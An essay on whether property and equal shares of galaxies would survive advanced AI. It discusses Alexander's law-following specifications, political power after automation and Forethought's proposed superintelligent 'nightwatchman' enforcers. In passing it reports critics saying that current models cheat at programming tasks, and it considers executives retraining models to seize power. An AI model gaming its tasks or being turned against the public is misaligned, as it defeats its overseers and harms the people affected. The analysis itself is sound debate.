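An AI that cared about people might not protect existing fortunes either. *On Owning Galaxies* says there is no reason why it would preserve whatever distribution existed when it took charge. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander imagines such AIs levelling wealth at once, or letting the rich enjoy their status for a generation or two so that they don't feel robbed. He is not optimistic about this, because AI companies would first have to tell their systems to use their own moral judgement.

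If they did, people might get equal shares without having to negotiate for them. But the AI might instead give more to people with greater needs, or include digital minds that human law had left out. It would probably be more likely to keep an equal division that people had already agreed on than one based on who owned AI shares in a particular year.

### An AI that obeys the law

In his main reply to *On Owning Galaxies*, posted in the discussion beneath it, Alexander agrees that nobody would own anything if AI were misaligned, meaning that its goals conflicted with what its makers intended. But he thinks there is a strong possibility that companies will succeed in their current attempts to make AI follow a written specification. He expects these specifications to keep requiring AI to serve its users well, obey national law and defer to some kind of corporate board, which the government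 would eventually join. A company might give much the same instructions to a good remote worker. He doubts there will be time to replace this approach before superintelligence arrives.

Policy-makers would then ask their AIs how to avoid disaster and get very good advice. The new economy would grow out of the old one, and money would keep its value, partly because the people in charge would be rich and partly because revolutions are hard to organise.

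Critics answered that today's models cheat at programming tasks, so they have not really absorbed their specifications, and that rules written for chatbots may not hold for a system that could overpower its makers. Alexander conceded that no current method of alignment works in every situation. But he argued that if people survive, somebody will have found a method that does, and it could well be this one. That is enough to justify planning for property, but it does not establish how likely survival is.

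Another worry is that the head of an AI company could rewrite the specification to serve himself. Alexander thinks this would be very hard, because the executive would have to replace the alignment team with people who were both loyal and extremely competent, then retrain every important model over several months without anyone alerting the government. The company would also need a decisive lead over all its rivals. A critic replied that a whole company might turn its AI against the rest of the world, in which case no one would have to conspire against colleagues.

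Alexander's answer works better against a lone plotter than against a coalition of business and government leaders. He expects such a coalition to keep money in use, since its members would have plenty. One ending of *AI 2027* describes this outcome. An oversight committee controls the AIs. Shares survive and many investors become billionaires, but their shares don't give them much power, and none ever ranks with the few people on the committee.

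Even a model that obeys the law might not enforce it. OpenAI's specification tells its models not to act as enforcers of laws or morality, so a model that would not steal a galaxy itself might not stop somebody else from stealing one.

If Alexander is right, ownership will be as secure as the law behind it. AI that protects a billionaire's shares because the law requires it would also enforce a law that taxed them away or gave everyone 2.5 galaxies. Equal shares would then depend on who could influence lawmakers.

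### Political power when nobody needs workers

A commenter on *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality* argues that beyond a certain point inequality reinforces itself, because the rich use what they have to take more, often by paying for favourable laws. Suppose somebody with $1 trillion owes $24 billion a year under a wealth tax of 2.4 per cent, the rate that would stop Emma's fortune from pulling away from Frank's. Candidates, parties and outside groups spent about $16 billion in total on the 2024 American federal elections. The owner could spend as much to get the tax repealed and recover the money within a year. If the government shared the revenue equally, the repeal would cost each American only about $70 a year, which is too little for most people to organise over.

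Money doesn't win every election, but the incentives still differ. The commenter concludes that a society can prevent extreme inequality only while people are still equal enough to agree to do so. This strengthens the case for an equal start, since nobody would begin with enough wealth to buy a legislature. It also supports correcting gaps while they are small.

Rich people could ignore everyone else more easily if they no longer needed them. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, explores this as an unlikely but catastrophic outcome. Historically, owners have depended on workers, and a country's output and military strength have depended on its population. If robots supplied that output and military strength instead, elites would have reason to undo reforms such as public education and no incentive to support a basic income. A few AI companies with close ties to the security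 services could also cut off any country that displeased them, with an effect like that of a national strike.

One of Carvalho's examples is the samurai, who lost their place in Japanese society when conscripted peasants with modern rifles could defeat them. A government that relies on conscripts has to care whether they are loyal, but Trammell and Patel note that one with robot soldiers could put down a revolution without any popular support. Forethought warns that even democratic countries could become autocratic once neither the economy nor the army needs human labour.

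Rich countries already support many people whose work they do not need. Self-interest may explain pensions, but few people who fund care for those born with severe disabilities expect to need it themselves. Trammell and Ho explain how such transfers can last even if each taxpayer would rather not pay. If one rich person evades tax, courts funded by the others' taxes make him pay. The others keep paying because the courts would do the same to them.

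This evidence is encouraging but limited. The people who now receive this support are a minority, and many of them vote. After full automation, a small number of owners would have to support nearly everybody, and they might also control the army. But supporting everybody could take only a small share of output. If output grew a hundredfold and the population stayed the same, 1 per cent of it would give everyone today's average income. That might keep people comfortable, but it would be far less than an equal share.

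Trammell and Patel think democracy can survive the loss of labour's value, though not by default. They think trying to keep human work essential forever is hopeless. But people can get power from their ability to cause destruction as well as from being needed for production, and that ability may be widespread even when nobody's work matters. Today it would be a crime for a worker to threaten to release a virus unless the rich paid him $100,000 a year, but Trammell and Patel point out that outlawing such threats is a political choice, not a technological fact. They hope for arrangements that give ordinary people enough power to demand a say, but not enough to devastate the world. They compare this to people going to the gym to regain the fitness they lost when they stopped doing physical work.

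The comparison makes this power sound safer than it is. If each of 8 billion people could cause a disaster and one in a million chose to do so each year, there would be 8,000 disasters a year. A milder version would give citizens switches to stop their own machines. People would probably have to secure any such power while employers and armies still needed them. Even if they did, a threat made on Earth would have little effect on an owner in another galaxy.

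### Enforcement between the stars

According to a historical comparison that Forethought cites, empires have held together with message delays of up to about three months, roughly the time a ship took to sail from England to Australia in the nineteenth century. By that standard, one government could rule the whole solar system, since a signal from Earth reaches Neptune in about four hours. But a signal takes more than four years to reach the nearest star and 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda. A claim to a star in Andromeda would have an even chance of lasting until the first ship arrived only if the risk of losing it stayed below about 1 in 3.6 million a year, and no human legal system has yet lasted 5,000 years.

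Punishing thieves afterwards would be slow, and nobody would want to do it. Forethought expects settlers near a conquered galaxy to strengthen their own defences rather than commit resources to a war on the victim's behalf.

Contracts have the same weakness. Suppose a woman on Earth runs blissful minds on her computers to please a man in Andromeda, who promises to run copies of her in return. She can't easily tell from a distance what his computers are doing. If he cheats, he gets more than two million years of her cooperation before she finds out.

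In August 2026 Forethought therefore proposed sending the enforcer along with the settlers, an idea that AI 2040's space supplement mentions in passing. It would work like this:

1. Every probe that leaves the solar system carries a superintelligent "nightwatchman", a name taken from Nozick's minimal state, which does little more than protect property and enforce contracts.
2. On arrival, the nightwatchman keeps enough power to defeat anyone else in that star system. It monitors industry and new AIs so that nobody can build a rival.
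3. It lets no probe leave without a copy of itself on board.
4. It stops settlers from seizing other people's resources, creating suffering on an enormous scale or building anything that could destroy the universe.
5. It can also enforce contracts with distant partners, and perhaps collect taxes.

The worst danger is vacuum decay, a hypothetical event that would destroy all matter inside a bubble expanding at light speed. Forethought cites an estimate of about 25 per cent for the chance that a fully advanced civilisation could trigger it deliberately.

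Such a system would need extraordinary reliability. If each of 10²² star systems had a one-in-a-trillion chance of a failed nightwatchman, about 10 billion would fail. Identical nightwatchmen could also share a fault. If each design had a 1 per cent chance of a hidden flaw, using one design everywhere would carry a 1 per cent chance of leaving every star system unprotected. With 100 independent designs, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one was flawed, but each flawed design would expose only a hundredth of the systems. Using many designs is therefore better against theft, which does local damage, but worse against vacuum decay, where one failure could be enough.

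The nightwatchman would severely restrict liberty. It might have to inspect every large industrial facility, and the settlers could never overthrow it. Under Forethought's plan, they would govern themselves in everything the universal code did not cover. Forethought says that no existing government deserves such power, and that Forethought itself would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the AI would enforce only that code.

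People could vote to update the code, but settlers 1,000 light years away would hear of each change 1,000 years late. Settlers beyond the halfway distance could never send a vote back to Earth. The initial rules would therefore matter a great deal, and a bad one might last as long as the nightwatchmen did.

A nightwatchman would be the most reliable enforcer of equal shares anyone has proposed. It could refuse to recognise the sale of an inalienable galaxy even if every human court had disappeared. But it would protect a billionaire's 400 million galaxies just as firmly, so the division would have to be fair before the first launch. It might also have to defend absent owners against the people living in their galaxies. If Dana stayed on Earth and kept her title, generations of settlers could be her tenants, never meeting her and unable to revolt. Letting settlers claim the land they lived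 on wouldավoid this, but people who stayed on Earth would lose their equal shares.

Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the expansion of space had carried galaxies too far apart to affect each other. Most people who ever live might be born after that, free from surveillance. By then nobody could use a title to another galaxy, but nothing would prevent a cruel government from torturing its own people.

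A reader of Forethought's proposal would first test the rules closer to home, raising everyone's resources tenfold at a time and seeing what went wrong before the next increase. Going from today's average energy use to an equal share of the Sun's output would take about thirteen such steps, all using resources that a signal from Earth could reach within a few hours.
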